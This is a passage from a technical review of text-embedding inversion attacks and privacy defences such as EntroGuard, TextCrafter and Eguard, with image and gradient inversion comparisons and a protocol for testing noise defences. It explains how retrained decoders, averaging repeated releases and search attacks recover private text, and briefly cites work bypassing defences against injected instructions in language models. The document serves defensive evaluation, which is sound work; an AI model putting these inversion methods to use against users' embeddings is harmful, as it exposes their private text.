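EntroGuard's scores of zero look more like decoder error than lost information. In the published example, GEIA's output for the question about diarrhoea was a long run of end-of-text tokens. Jin and colleagues remove these tokens before scoring, so the output becomes empty and scores zero whatever the embedding contains.

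A score of zero is also lower than guessing would achieve. Many Bing questions begin with "what is", so an attacker who ignored the embedding and always wrote "what is the" would match some pairs of words. In Chen and colleagues' ALGEN experiments, the decoder scored a ROUGE-L of 12 out of 100 on random vectors. A decoder that scores below guessing is doing something wrong, which an attacker would notice and try to fix.

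Jin and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and checked whether sensitive tokens still ranked high among the decoder's predictions. Only 0.14% of the sensitive tokens appeared among the ten most probable, and the average rank of sensitive tokens was about 12,600. Jin and colleagues conclude that sensitive tokens were indistinguishable from irrelevant ones.

That conclusion needs a comparison with irrelevant tokens, which the paper does not report. If the decoder used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random order would give an average rank of about 25,000, and equal probabilities would each be about 0.00002. The sensitive tokens ranked twice as high, and their average probability was 0.00016, eight times the equal-probability value. They may be more common than the average token, or the embedding may still raise their probability. Running the decoder on embeddings of unrelated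 texts would distinguish between these explanations. The check also used a static decoder, so it can't show what a retrained one would learn.

In another experiment, they did retrain the attacker, over ten rounds. In each round, the attacker trained on embeddings from the current generator, and the defender then updated the generator against the new attacker. After the tenth update, BLEU-2 was 0.012, BiNLI was 0.001, and search quality was 4.5% below its unprotected level.

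These scores were measured after the defender's last update, so they show that the defender can defeat the latest known attacker, but not how much that attacker recovered before the update. In practice the attacker can act last, because the cloud provider can store every embedding it receives and train a decoder later. Updating the generator on users' devices does not change embeddings the provider already has.

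Jin and colleagues consider it hard for an attacker to collect many private texts paired with their protected embeddings. But the attacker doesn't need private texts, because Jin and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the encoder and has public text similar to the user's. The generator runs on users' devices, so a provider could install the software, enter public questions and record the protected embeddings. ALGEN needs few examples, and Zero2Text needs none. Raelijohn and colleagues list Zero2Text as requiring only query access.

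### Defences trained without a surrogate decoder

Other learned defences do not rely on a surrogate decoder. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to add noise that hides personal information from a classifier. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes Eguard, which replaces the embedding with the output of a large network. Liu, Yao and colleagues presented a revised version of this method in *Eguard* at the AAAI conference in 2026. Tsai and colleagues shape random noise so that it falls mainly on coordinates that reveal a chosen concept, such as names.

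| Defence | What training optimises | Attackers tried | Retrained on protected embeddings? | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntroGuard | Surrogate's entropy and errors | GEIA with three language models, Vec2Text | Yes, but scored only after the defender's update | Near zero for GEIA, about half the meaning score for Vec2Text |
| TextCrafter | Output of a personal-information classifier, distance to a cluster centre | Vec2Text | None reported | BLEU of 1 to 3 out of 100 |
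| Eguard, 2024 version | Estimated information about the text, task performance | GPT-2 decoder, network that reverses the defence | Yes, for one task | F1 of about 6% after retraining |
| Eguard, AAAI 2026 version | As in 2024, plus a term for words and their antonyms | Decoders based on GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | No scores reported | F1 of about 4% |
| Concept-aware noise | Which coordinates reveal the chosen concept | Vec2Text, GEIA, word classifier | Yes, all three | 53% of sensitive words on FiQA at a usable setting |

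TextCrafter uses reinforcement learning, in which a network tries perturbations and learns from a numerical reward. The reward for a protected embedding y is

−α‖y − z‖ − β p(y) − γ‖y − c‖,

where p(y) is the classifier's probability that the text contains personal information and c is the centre of a cluster of embeddings. The first term is supposed to keep the change small. But TextCrafter rescales every perturbation to the same length, so this term is constant and has no influence on training. TextCrafter also removes the part of the perturbation along a learned "sensitive" direction. The embedding's original value in that direction therefore passes through unchanged, which is a strange choice for hiding sensitive information.

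In the main experiment, TextCrafter's perturbation has a length of 2.5, nearly as long as Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, a level that makes search unusable. Tang and colleagues tested only classification, and accuracy on their four tasks was 75% to 79% with TextCrafter, 63% to 73% with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, and 86% to 98.5% without protection. Vec2Text recovered almost nothing with either defence. TextCrafter therefore preserved more classification accuracy than Gaussian noise of similar size, but the experiment does not show that it would do the same for search. Tang and colleagues criticise plain noise because adaptive attackers can filter it, but they report no adaptive attack on TextCrafter.

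Eguard tries to reduce the mutual information between the text and the protected embedding, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. It can't calculate this directly, so it trains another network S to tell matching pairs of texts and embeddings from mismatched ones. The estimate is

average of S over matching pairs − log(average of exp(S) over mismatched pairs),

with a vector z from a separate text-compression network standing in for the text. Eguard then trains its main network to lower the estimate while still doing well on a chosen task.

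For any S, this formula gives a lower bound on the mutual information between z and the embedding. The bound can be low because the embedding contains little information about z, or because S is poor at extracting the information that is there. A defence that minimises the bound can therefore overfit to S, just as EntroGuard can overfit to its surrogate.

It is also unclear which training objective produced the paper's scores for T5 and Llama 2 embeddings, because its two versions report identical scores but give different objectives. The equations in the 2024 version maximise the mutual information, contrary to the stated aim, while those in the 2026 version minimise it. The 2026 version also adds the antonym term, intended to keep opposite meanings distinct.

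### Results with retrained attackers

Liu and colleagues compared Eguard with two defences based on differential privacy and with FGSM, a one-step method related to PGD. The table gives their results for T5 embeddings as percentages. F1 is the score of a GPT-2 decoder, and accuracy measures how well the embeddings still work for their intended task.

| Defence | F1, film reviews | Accuracy, sentiment | F1, questions | Accuracy, question search |
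|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 94.3 | 98.2 | 96.9 |
| FGSM | 14.2 | 82.7 | 36.3 | 80.3 |
| DP-Forward | 9.4 | 60.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Sanitization | 6.8 | 54.6 | 23.5 | 50.2 |
| Eguard | 4.8 | 93.8 | 3.6 | 96.7 |

The differential privacy baselines lowered leakage, but they also reduced accuracy on the sentiment task to near the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. A fairer comparison would adjust each defence to the same accuracy before measuring leakage, or at least report results for several values of epsilon.

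The 2024 version then tests two attackers with full access to the defence. One trained a decoder on protected embeddings and reached an F1 of about 6%. The other trained a network to turn protected embeddings back into clean ones and recovered less than 8% of the tokens. These tests are useful because neither Jin and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report how much a retrained attacker recovers from their defence.

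However, Liu and colleagues ran them only for the sentiment task. A network trained for that task can discard nearly everything except whether a review is positive or negative. Search and summarisation need much more information. A T5 decoder wrote summaries from the protected embeddings with a ROUGE score of 38.3, compared with 39.6 from clean ones, which suggests that the protected embeddings still reveal the gist of the documents. Retraining an attacker on the summarisation or question task would be a much harder test of the defence.

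Eguard also requires matching changes to the queries and the database, because its output no longer lies in the encoder's original space. EntroGuard keeps the protected query close to the original, so a cloud provider can leave its database unchanged. When Liu and colleagues applied an Eguard network trained for one encoder to another encoder's embeddings, both protection and accuracy fell.

Tsai and colleagues, who retrained all their attackers, report much weaker results than the other teams. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, concept-aware noise at epsilon = 20 preserved 97% of search quality. Vec2Text still recovered 53.4% of the sensitive words, compared with 55.7% under evenly spread noise and 77.4% without protection. The advantage over evenly spread noise was larger on a collection of Quora questions, where Vec2Text recovered 68.0% under concept-aware noise and 75.6% under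 evenly spread noise. On STS14, a set of sentence pairs, concept-aware noise leaked slightly more than evenly spread noise at epsilon values of 20 to 40.

Tsai and colleagues also built a version with access to the attack model, which placed the noise on the coordinates that most influenced that model's predictions. On FiQA, it lowered leakage from 31.6% to 22.4% at epsilon = 10, but only from 53.4% to 51.3% at epsilon = 20, where search still works well. They describe retraining the attackers for the ordinary defences but not for this version, so even these reductions may be overstated.

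Similarly, a defence tuned to particular words protects other words less. When Tsai and colleagues protected the name of a weekday, leakage fell by 76% for that word, by 46% for similar words and by 12% for unrelated ones.

### Why tuning to one attacker overfits

A defender who trains a generator G against a surrogate S minimises leak(G, S). The user needs the largest leakage over all realistic attackers to be small:

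max over A of leak(G, A).

This maximum is at least leak(G, S) if the surrogate is among the attackers. Training directly lowers the surrogate's score and affects other attackers only to the extent that they share the surrogate's weaknesses.

In the worst case, a perturbation can defeat every static decoder without hiding anything. Suppose a generator adds the same vector to every unit-length embedding, and this vector has length 0.277 and is perpendicular to the embeddings. The cosine distance between each original embedding and its protected version is 0.036, which is within EntroGuard's limit. If all the decoders fail when their input shifts in that direction, every static test gives a score near zero. An attacker can estimate the shift by subtracting the average of 10,000 clean embeddings from the average of 10,000 protected ones. If both sets contain similar texts, the error in this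 estimate is about 0.014 at most. Subtracting the estimate from the protected embeddings then restores each one almost exactly.

EntroGuard's generator can change each text's embedding differently, so subtracting an average change would not be enough to undo it. But the generator is deterministic. If it maps different embeddings to different outputs, it loses no information, and a sufficiently good retrained decoder could reverse it. The only randomness comes from the noise that EntroGuard adds when the generator's change is smaller than the permitted distance.

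A fixed rule can also destroy information. For example, a generator could replace every embedding within 15 degrees of a chosen point with that point. No decoder could then distinguish those texts, however long it trained, but search could not distinguish them either. EntroGuard's losses do not require this loss of information, because they reward any change that disrupts the surrogate, including changes that an attacker can reverse.

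Perturbations designed against a decoder have another weakness against search attacks, which compare the embeddings of guessed texts with the target. If the attacker has the encoder but not the generator, a perturbation within the limit can make a wrong text match better than the true one by pointing straight at the wrong text's embedding. This can work even when the two texts have a cosine similarity as low as 0.86, whereas random noise rarely makes a wrong text win when the similarity is below 0.99. But designing a perturbation against a decoder does not direct it towards a plausible wrong text. An attacker who also has the generator can apply it to each guess before comparing embeddings. The true text then matches the target exactly whenever EntroGuard has added no random noise. Against this attacker, a learned perturbation can protect less than random noise of the same size. The papers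 proposing these defences report no tests against ZSinvert, the search attack that Zhang and colleagues found unaffected by noise at σ = 0.01.

### Evidence that protection transfers

Testing attackers that work differently from the surrogate would give better evidence of transfer. A defender who trained against GPT-2 could test a T5 decoder, ALGEN and a search attack, none of which influenced the design. Each learned attacker should also be retrained on protected embeddings after the defender has fixed the generator. Comparing its scores before and after retraining would show how much of the protection came from the inputs being unfamiliar to the attacker. Running a language model without the embedding would show how much of the text an attacker could have guessed anyway.

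In research on image attacks, for example, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tests nine defences with both a standard attack and adapted versions, then reports the largest increase in leakage for each defence. The adaptations are only a different loss function and a learning rate ten times as high.

Retrained attackers can overfit too, so one failed attack doesn't show that a defence works. *DeepInvert* describes an attacker who copies a defence but doesn't know its random settings. A decoder trained on one simulated copy worked well on that copy but often failed on the real system. Training on several copies with different settings greatly improved the attack. Someone testing EntroGuard without the deployed generator could likewise train several generators of their own and train a decoder on all of them. Against plain noise, too, ordinary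 retraining recovered far less text than Wang and colleagues did by adding a denoiser.

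## The same comparison for image features and shared gradients

Few text studies have tested an optimisation attack and a learned decoder on the same protected embeddings. Image researchers have made this comparison more often. They also find defences that stop optimisation attacks but not learned decoders, although plain noise is not always one of them.

### Two attacks on image features

In split inference, a device runs the first layers of a neural network on an image and sends the resulting numbers, called features, to a server that runs the remaining layers. Write f for the device's part of the network, so the server receives z = f(x). An optimisation attack starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them until their features match z:

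x ← x − η ∇(‖f(x) − z‖² + λR(x)).

Here η is the step size, and R(x) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels because real images are mostly smooth. The attacker needs the parameters of f to calculate the gradient.

Alternatively, the attacker can train a decoder G on other images x′ to minimise the average of ‖G(f(x′)) − x′‖². Training needs only pairs of images and features, and the trained decoder inverts new features without further optimisation, as *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) points out. Recent decoders such as the one in *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) produce a detailed image in a single pass.

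*How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests both attacks against the same defences. One defence adds Gaussian noise to the features. Two others, CLUB and VIB, estimate the mutual information between image and features and penalise it during training, so that the device's layers learn to send less information about the image. The attacker trained the decoder on protected features from other images, so the decoder was adaptive.

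The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstruction and its structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and FaceScrub contains the faces of 530 actors. The small network has four convolutional blocks, two of them on the device, and ResNet-18 is deeper.

| Images and network | Defence | Accuracy (%) | Error, optimisation | SSIM, optimisation | Error, decoder | SSIM, decoder |
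|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | None | 88.3 | 0.0045 | 0.988 | 0.0017 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Noise, σ = 0.8 | 74.9 | 0.0291 | 0.914 | 0.0172 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | CLUB | 83.5 | 0.5715 | 0.135 | 0.0062 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | VIB | 88.2 | 0.5552 | 0.036 | 0.0042 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | 90.4 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |
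| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Noise, σ = 2 | 81.4 | 0.0035 | 0.987 | 0.0054 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CLUB | 88.0 | 0.00003 | 1.000 | 0.0058 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | VIB | 89.2 | 0.5869 | 0.022 | 0.0020 | 0.993 |
| FaceScrub, small network | None | 88.3 | 0.0005 | 0.997 | 0.0006 | 0.991 |
| FaceScrub, small network | CLUB | 81.6 | 0.7449 | 0.003 | 0.0060 | 0.968 |
| FaceScrub, small network | VIB | 88.1 | 0.7354 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.982 |

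Noise lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points and stopped neither attack. Randomly dropping 80% of the features reduced the small network's accuracy to 21%, yet both attacks still reached an SSIM of about 0.95. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compare the decoder to a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore damaged inputs. This comparison does not explain why the optimisation attack also worked. A likely reason is that the small network's device sends about 65,500 numbers for an image with 12,288 colour values. Many features depend on each pixel, so fitting an image to all of them averages out much of the noise.

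### When only optimisation fails

On the small network, CLUB stopped the optimisation attack but hardly affected the decoder. The decoder's success shows that the protected features still contained nearly the whole image, which the optimisation attack failed to extract.

The optimisation attack's error against CLUB was 0.57, which also suggests that the search failed. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a variance of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's other scores imply that it adds up the error over the three colour channels, so a uniform picture in the average colour would have an error of about 0.19, a third of the attack's.

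On ResNet-18, optimisation reconstructed the images almost perfectly despite CLUB. BiDO, which penalises statistical dependence between images and features, also lost its effect, with the optimisation attack's SSIM rising from 0.014 on the small network to above 0.999 on ResNet-18. Of the defences in the table, only VIB stopped optimisation in all three settings, but it never stopped the decoder.

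Liu, Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence, SiftFunnel, which sends fewer features and penalises their correlation with the image. It did much better against the decoder, whose reconstructions on ResNet-18 had an SSIM of at most 0.30. But SSIM rose to 0.82 when they attacked the output of the module that expands these features on the server. The server computes that output from the transmitted features alone, so those features must have contained the extra detail. Liu, Zhu and colleagues consider this attack idealised because it requires full knowledge of the server's model, but in split inference the suspected attacker runs the server.

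A decoder can also fail because it relies on a particular input layout. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) studied vision transformers, which represent an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch. Shuffling the vectors cut a standard decoder's average SSIM from 0.700 to 0.246. But each vector still contained information about its patch's position, so Leggio and colleagues trained a second network to predict the positions and put the vectors back in order, which largely undid the defence.

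### A limit based on conditional entropy

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, derived a limit that applies to every attack. The conditional entropy H(x | z) measures how uncertain the image remains once the attacker has the features. For an image with d colour values, the average squared error of any reconstruction is at least

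exp(2H(x | z)/d) / (2πe).

The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so high remaining uncertainty about the image requires high variance. Even the best guess, which is the average of all plausible images, has an expected squared error equal to that variance.

To increase H(x | z), the defender adds Gaussian noise and trains the network to group clean features into tight clusters. A cluster with probability π and covariance Σ adds at most

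π · (−log π + ½ log(|Σ + N| / |N|))

to the information that gets through, where N is the covariance of the noise. The second term is the Gaussian channel limit used earlier for embeddings, extended to features that vary by different amounts in different directions. Without noise it is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The method, conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), can be added to other defences. The next table shows its effect against two attacks when it is added to a defence that combines noise with training against a surrogate decoder. One attack uses an ordinary decoder, and the other uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Both attackers had the encoder and its training images.

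| Images | Defence | Accuracy (%) | Error, decoder | Error, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.9 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise and surrogate | 87.8 | 0.0336 | 0.0342 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, surrogate and CEM | 87.6 | 0.0355 | 0.0363 |
| FaceScrub | None | 86.7 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |
| FaceScrub | Noise and surrogate | 80.1 | 0.0155 | 0.0158 |
| FaceScrub | Noise, surrogate and CEM | 80.3 | 0.0211 | 0.0231 |

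On CIFAR-10, the full defence raised the decoder's error to more than half of 0.06, the error of a uniform picture. This is substantial protection against an adaptive decoder, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. Most of the protection came from the existing defence. CEM added 6%, compared with 36% on FaceScrub.

The theorem does not certify these errors, because the cluster model is an approximation. Nobody can calculate H(x) for natural images either, so Xia and colleagues report only relative values of the conditional entropy. The close agreement between the two attacks is weak evidence, because the GAN uses the same decoder network as its generator. Xia and colleagues did not test an optimisation attack.

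### Gradient inversion and Soteria

Federated learning lets phones or hospitals train a shared model without uploading their data. A server sends out the model, and each participant returns a gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the model's error on that participant's data. That gradient can reveal the data. In a layer that computes Ax + b, the gradient for one row of A is the input x multiplied by the gradient for the matching entry of b, so the server can divide the first by the second to recover x. If these gradients are (0.1, 0.4) and 0.5, the input was (0.2, 0.8). When the server cannot do this division, it can search for an image whose gradient matches the one it received.

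Soteria is a defence that alters the gradient of one layer to make the reconstructed image differ as much as possible from the original. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested it against five optimisation attacks. Two adjust pixels directly. The other three search only the images that a pre-trained GAN can generate, which restricts them to plausible images, much as a language model restricts ZSinvert to plausible text. The table gives SSIM on ImageNet photographs.

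| Attack | Searches over | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.1 | Soteria | CENSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Pixels | 0.231 | 0.175 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| GI | Pixels | 0.240 | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| GGL | GAN images | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| GIAS | GAN images | 0.310 | 0.185 | 0.266 | 0.014 |
| GIFD | GAN images | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.434 | 0.009 |

Soteria reduced the SSIM of IG's reconstructions by 94% but that of GIFD's by only 4%. Each figure is an average over only ten images, in the setting that most favours the attacker, where the gradient comes from a single image at the start of training. Most of these attacks stopped working after the first few rounds.

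GGL scores badly even without a defence, although its pictures look convincing. It infers the image's class from the gradient and generates a typical image of that class, so six different bird photographs produced six similar birds. A realistic reconstruction may therefore reveal only the original's class.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that Soteria works against pixel searches because it simulates such a search when choosing what to alter, and that it cannot simulate a GAN in the same way. But attackers do not need a GAN to defeat Soteria. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021), Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues ran an ordinary pixel search that ignored the altered layer and matched the gradients of the others. Early in training, this search reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. An attacker who does not know which layer Soteria altered can try leaving out each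 in turn. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) also attacked Soteria, using a trained network to clean up the reconstructed images.

Zhang, Cheng and their co-authors propose CENSOR, a defence that replaces each layer's gradient with a random vector perpendicular to it. CENSOR draws 20 such sets of vectors and sends the set that most reduces the model's error. No attack in the table had an SSIM above 0.014 against it. However, CENSOR rescales each vector to the length of the true gradient, so the server still receives those lengths exactly. An attacker with a list of possible images could compute their gradients and look for matching lengths. These reconstruction scores would not measure that leak.

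### Training on protected gradients

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that existing defences could stop the best attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) then built an attacker that applies the defence to gradients from its own images and trains a small network to recover those images from the protected gradients, just as a text decoder can train on noisy embeddings. The table gives mean squared errors for CIFAR-10 images and gradients from LeNet, a small image classifier.

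| Attack | No defence | Only signs sent | 99% of entries removed | Noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search (IG) | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Search with a GAN (GI-GIP) | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Trained network | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |

The GAN search was the best attack without a defence, but under noise its error was twice that of a uniform image. Using a GAN to favour realistic images was not enough to overcome the noise. Training an attack on noisy gradients reduced the error to 0.012.

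Better tuning might have helped the searches too. Balunović and colleagues tried 480 combinations of settings for their pixel searches on a different network. With the same noise level (σ = 0.1), their scores at the start of training correspond to an error of about 0.007. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but this result is a strong reason to doubt that noise at that level stops optimisation in general.

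They also tested a defence that deletes a random half of the gradient's entries before adding noise. Scoring candidates with the defence's exact probability distribution reduced the error by about 60% compared with squared distance. For Gaussian noise alone, squared distance is already the right score, and the two methods had similar errors.

Wu and colleagues also ran their attack on text. When BERT was learning to classify sentences, their trained network recovered 62% of tokens from clean gradients and 54% from noisy ones, while TAG, a search attack, recovered 8% and 5%. In a test with a different language model, TAG's accuracy rose from 74% to 100% when participants sent only the signs of their gradients. Removing information cannot make a text more recoverable, so TAG's lower score on full gradients came from a weakness in the attack.

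The trained attacker did nearly as well with 5,000 training images as with 50,000. When it trained only on classes that the victim did not have, its error was very high, but adding synthetic images with similar statistics reduced the error under noise to 0.029.

### What carries over to text embeddings

The finding that carries over most directly is that training on protected data helps the attacker. This was true for noisy gradients as well as noisy text embeddings, and in both cases a static or poorly tuned attack made the defence look stronger than it was. The image results also show why it is useful to run both an optimisation attack and a learned decoder on the same data. If either recovers the input, the other's failure can't be due to missing information.

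Knowledge of what inputs usually look like also helps in both fields, but it can produce convincing wrong guesses, such as GGL's birds.

Optimisation works differently on text than on images. An attacker with the network's parameters can change a pixel slightly and follow the encoder's gradient towards a better match, and an image with small errors is still recognisable. Text attacks such as ZSinvert test whole tokens instead and need only query access. That pixel searches succeed under noise therefore does not show that a text search would.

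An image network's early layers also produce separate features for each part of the image, so a decoder can reconstruct it one region at a time. This is closer to BeamClean's setting, with one noisy vector per token, than to a single embedding that mixes a whole text into 768 numbers. Noise that leaves an image recoverable might hide many details of a text.

Defences that limit information may also be harder to use for text search, which needs far more detail about each input than sorting images into ten classes does.

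## How to test a noise defence against both attack families

Researchers in neighbouring fields have often re-tested published defences with stronger attacks, and most of those defences failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but they commonly reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adjusting them to the new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences meant to stop language models from following harmful or injected instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

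Tests of noisy embeddings can go wrong in the same way, and they can also miss a leak when the evaluator tries only one family of attack. The protocol below covers both, and its order matters because later steps depend on choices made in earlier ones.

### Decide what the attacker knows

The evaluator should first write down what the attacker has, because the same noise can stop one attacker and barely slow another. A good default is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) applies this principle to vectors that a phone sends to a remote language model, and gives the attacker all the weights of the defence. For a noise defence, the attacker should know the encoder, the type of noise, σ and any network that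 shapes the noise, but not the random draws.

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the attacker can't obtain the networks that produce TextCrafter's perturbation. But in one of their scenarios, the attacker copies the embedding from the device's memory, and such an attacker might copy the networks too.

The description should also settle these points:

- whether the encoder returns clean or noisy embeddings of the attacker's guesses
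- how many pairs of texts and embeddings the attacker can collect
- how many noisy copies of the hidden text the attacker receives
- how many queries and how much computing time each attack may use

The query budget can determine the result. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, ZSinvert tries 30 next tokens for each of 30 partial texts, so it embeds 900 texts per step. A 32-token text therefore takes about 29,000 queries per round, or about 260,000 over nine rounds. A full Vec2Text attack embeds only about 3,200 guesses per text but first needs millions of training pairs. A limit of 5,000 queries per text would stop ZSinvert early in its first round and leave Vec2Text unaffected.

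A fairer rule is to increase each attack's budget until its score stops improving. ZSinvert's F1 levelled off after about six rounds, while Morris and colleagues found that Vec2Text kept improving with more search.

### Give every attack the same task

Every attack should target the same noisy embeddings of the same texts from the same encoder. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the encoders rather than the attacks, as it may in the comparison of Vec2Text with GEIA. Testing on two or more encoders is better than testing on one, provided that every attack runs on each.

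The test texts should match the length of the texts Vec2Text trained on. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found that Vec2Text can lose much of its accuracy on shorter texts. Length hardly affects ZSinvert's word overlap, with an F1 of 52.4 out of 100 on 16-token texts and 52.8 on 128-token texts. Testing on texts that are too short would therefore make search look stronger relative to Vec2Text than it is. The evaluator should also train all the learned attacks on the same collection, after removing any test texts from it.

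Next, the evaluator should measure the length of the clean vectors and report the noise relative to it, σ√d/‖z‖, along with the average cosine similarity between clean and noisy embeddings, so that other researchers can compare the result with tests on different encoders.

### Run every attack without noise first

Before adding noise, the evaluator should check that each attack reaches roughly its published score on clean embeddings, or at least does far better than guessing. If an attack already fails on clean embeddings, its failure on noisy ones is no evidence that the noise works. The check also catches mistakes in the evaluator's own code. Wang and colleagues report no such check for ZSinvert.

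### Sweep the noise and plot leakage against utility

The usual noise levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 are too far apart to compare how much noise each attack tolerates. For unit-length embeddings with 768 dimensions, a better series would be 0.005, 0.007, 0.01, 0.014, 0.02, 0.028 and 0.04, each with about twice the noise power of the one before.

The evaluator should measure search quality at every noise level, on the same encoder used to test the attacks, adding noise to the queries, the documents or both, as the real system would. Zhang and colleagues label search quality "high" at σ = 0.01 for all four of their encoders, but the measurements they cite are for GTR alone. Plotting leakage against search quality, with one curve per attack, then shows how much each attack recovers at the lowest search quality that users will accept.

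The same plot allows a fair comparison between defences. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five defences against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The original papers had compared their defences with differentially private training, which adds noise while the model learns, but they had used so much noise that the model's accuracy never exceeded 80%. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise until accuracy matched that of the newer defences. This made the formal privacy guarantee meaningless, but the noise still gave better privacy in practice than all five defences.

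For embeddings, the equivalent baseline is plain Gaussian noise tuned to the same search quality. The extra network in a learned defence such as EntroGuard is useful only if the defence leaks less than this baseline against the same retrained attackers.

### The minimum set of attackers

The next table lists seven attackers. Together they cover both families, and the static and retrained pairs help explain why an attack fails.

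| Attacker | Training embeddings | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-guided search, such as ZSinvert | None from the target encoder | Whether matching the noisy embedding still leads to the text |
| Vec2Text, static | Clean | Whether noise breaks the existing tool |
| Vec2Text, retrained | Protected | Whether the tool failed only because noisy inputs were unfamiliar |
| One-pass decoder, static | Clean | Whether text leaks without a correction loop |
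| One-pass decoder, retrained | Protected | How much more a decoder recovers once it has learned the noise |
| Denoising decoder, such as DAEI | Protected | Whether ordinary retraining missed recoverable text |
| Decoder stronger than the defender's surrogate | Protected | Whether protection depends on the surrogate's weaknesses |

Plain noise has no surrogate, but a larger decoder is still worth testing, because a small one may be unable to learn which directions to ignore. Elaasar and Lopes similarly warn against treating their Vec2Text results as a general ranking of encoders by privacy.

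An adaptive attack should recover at least as much from protected embeddings as one that ignores the defence. If a retrained decoder scores lower than the static one, its training has gone wrong, and the evaluator should fix it before drawing any conclusions. For Vec2Text, the evaluator should score both the first guess and the corrected text, because noise can cause the corrections to make the text less accurate.

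Tramèr and colleagues also found that many attacks had failed because they optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search would have missed the right answer. ZSinvert's results show how this can happen with text. On clean GTR embeddings, its correcting model raised F1 from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowered the cosine similarity with the target from 0.937 to 0.874. An evaluator who kept only the output with the highest cosine similarity would have discarded the better reconstruction.

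These seven attackers are a minimum. Tramèr and colleagues needed different attacks for different defences and concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. The evaluator should therefore identify what is unusual about the defence and build at least one attack that targets it. This need not be a large project, because Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

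### Let the attacker train last

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to respond to the new version. Jin and colleagues retrained their attacker against EntroGuard, but published only scores measured after the defender's final update.

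The measured strength of a defence can depend on whether the attacker is trained before or after the defence is finished. Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained a network to add a correction to each vector while an adversary tried to recover the tokens. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50%. A new attacker trained on the finished defence reached more than 85%, because the network had learned to counter the first adversary without removing the token information from the vectors.

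They also proved why this can happen. Suppose the defence releases z + δ(z), where δ is a deterministic function that changes by less than D between any two vectors a distance D apart. The change in δ is then too small to cancel the difference between the vectors, so two different vectors never produce the same output. In principle, an attacker can always undo such a defence. But δ can still move two vectors very close together, and a little random noise might then hide the remaining difference.

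Noorbakhsh and colleagues propose a different defence, which passes each vector through a much smaller one. They say that new attackers did about as well against it as the adversary used in training, but their results vary. With LLaMA-2-7B on medical notes, at one of the strictest settings, the training adversary recovered 12.5% of tokens and a new attacker recovered 34.8%. On airline reviews, the new attacker sometimes did worse, in one case recovering 32.4% to the training adversary's 49.7%. Evaluators should therefore report the result of the best attacker in each setting.

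The defender freezes the defence and gives the evaluator a working copy. The evaluator uses it to protect a large set of public texts, trains each decoder on the results, and chooses the decoder's settings on a separate validation set. The evaluator scores the decoders on the test texts only after completing these steps.

### Attack repeated releases of one text

A user may ask the same question every week, and a company may rebuild its database every month. If the defence draws new noise each time, the attacker can average the n copies:

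ȳ = z + (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n.

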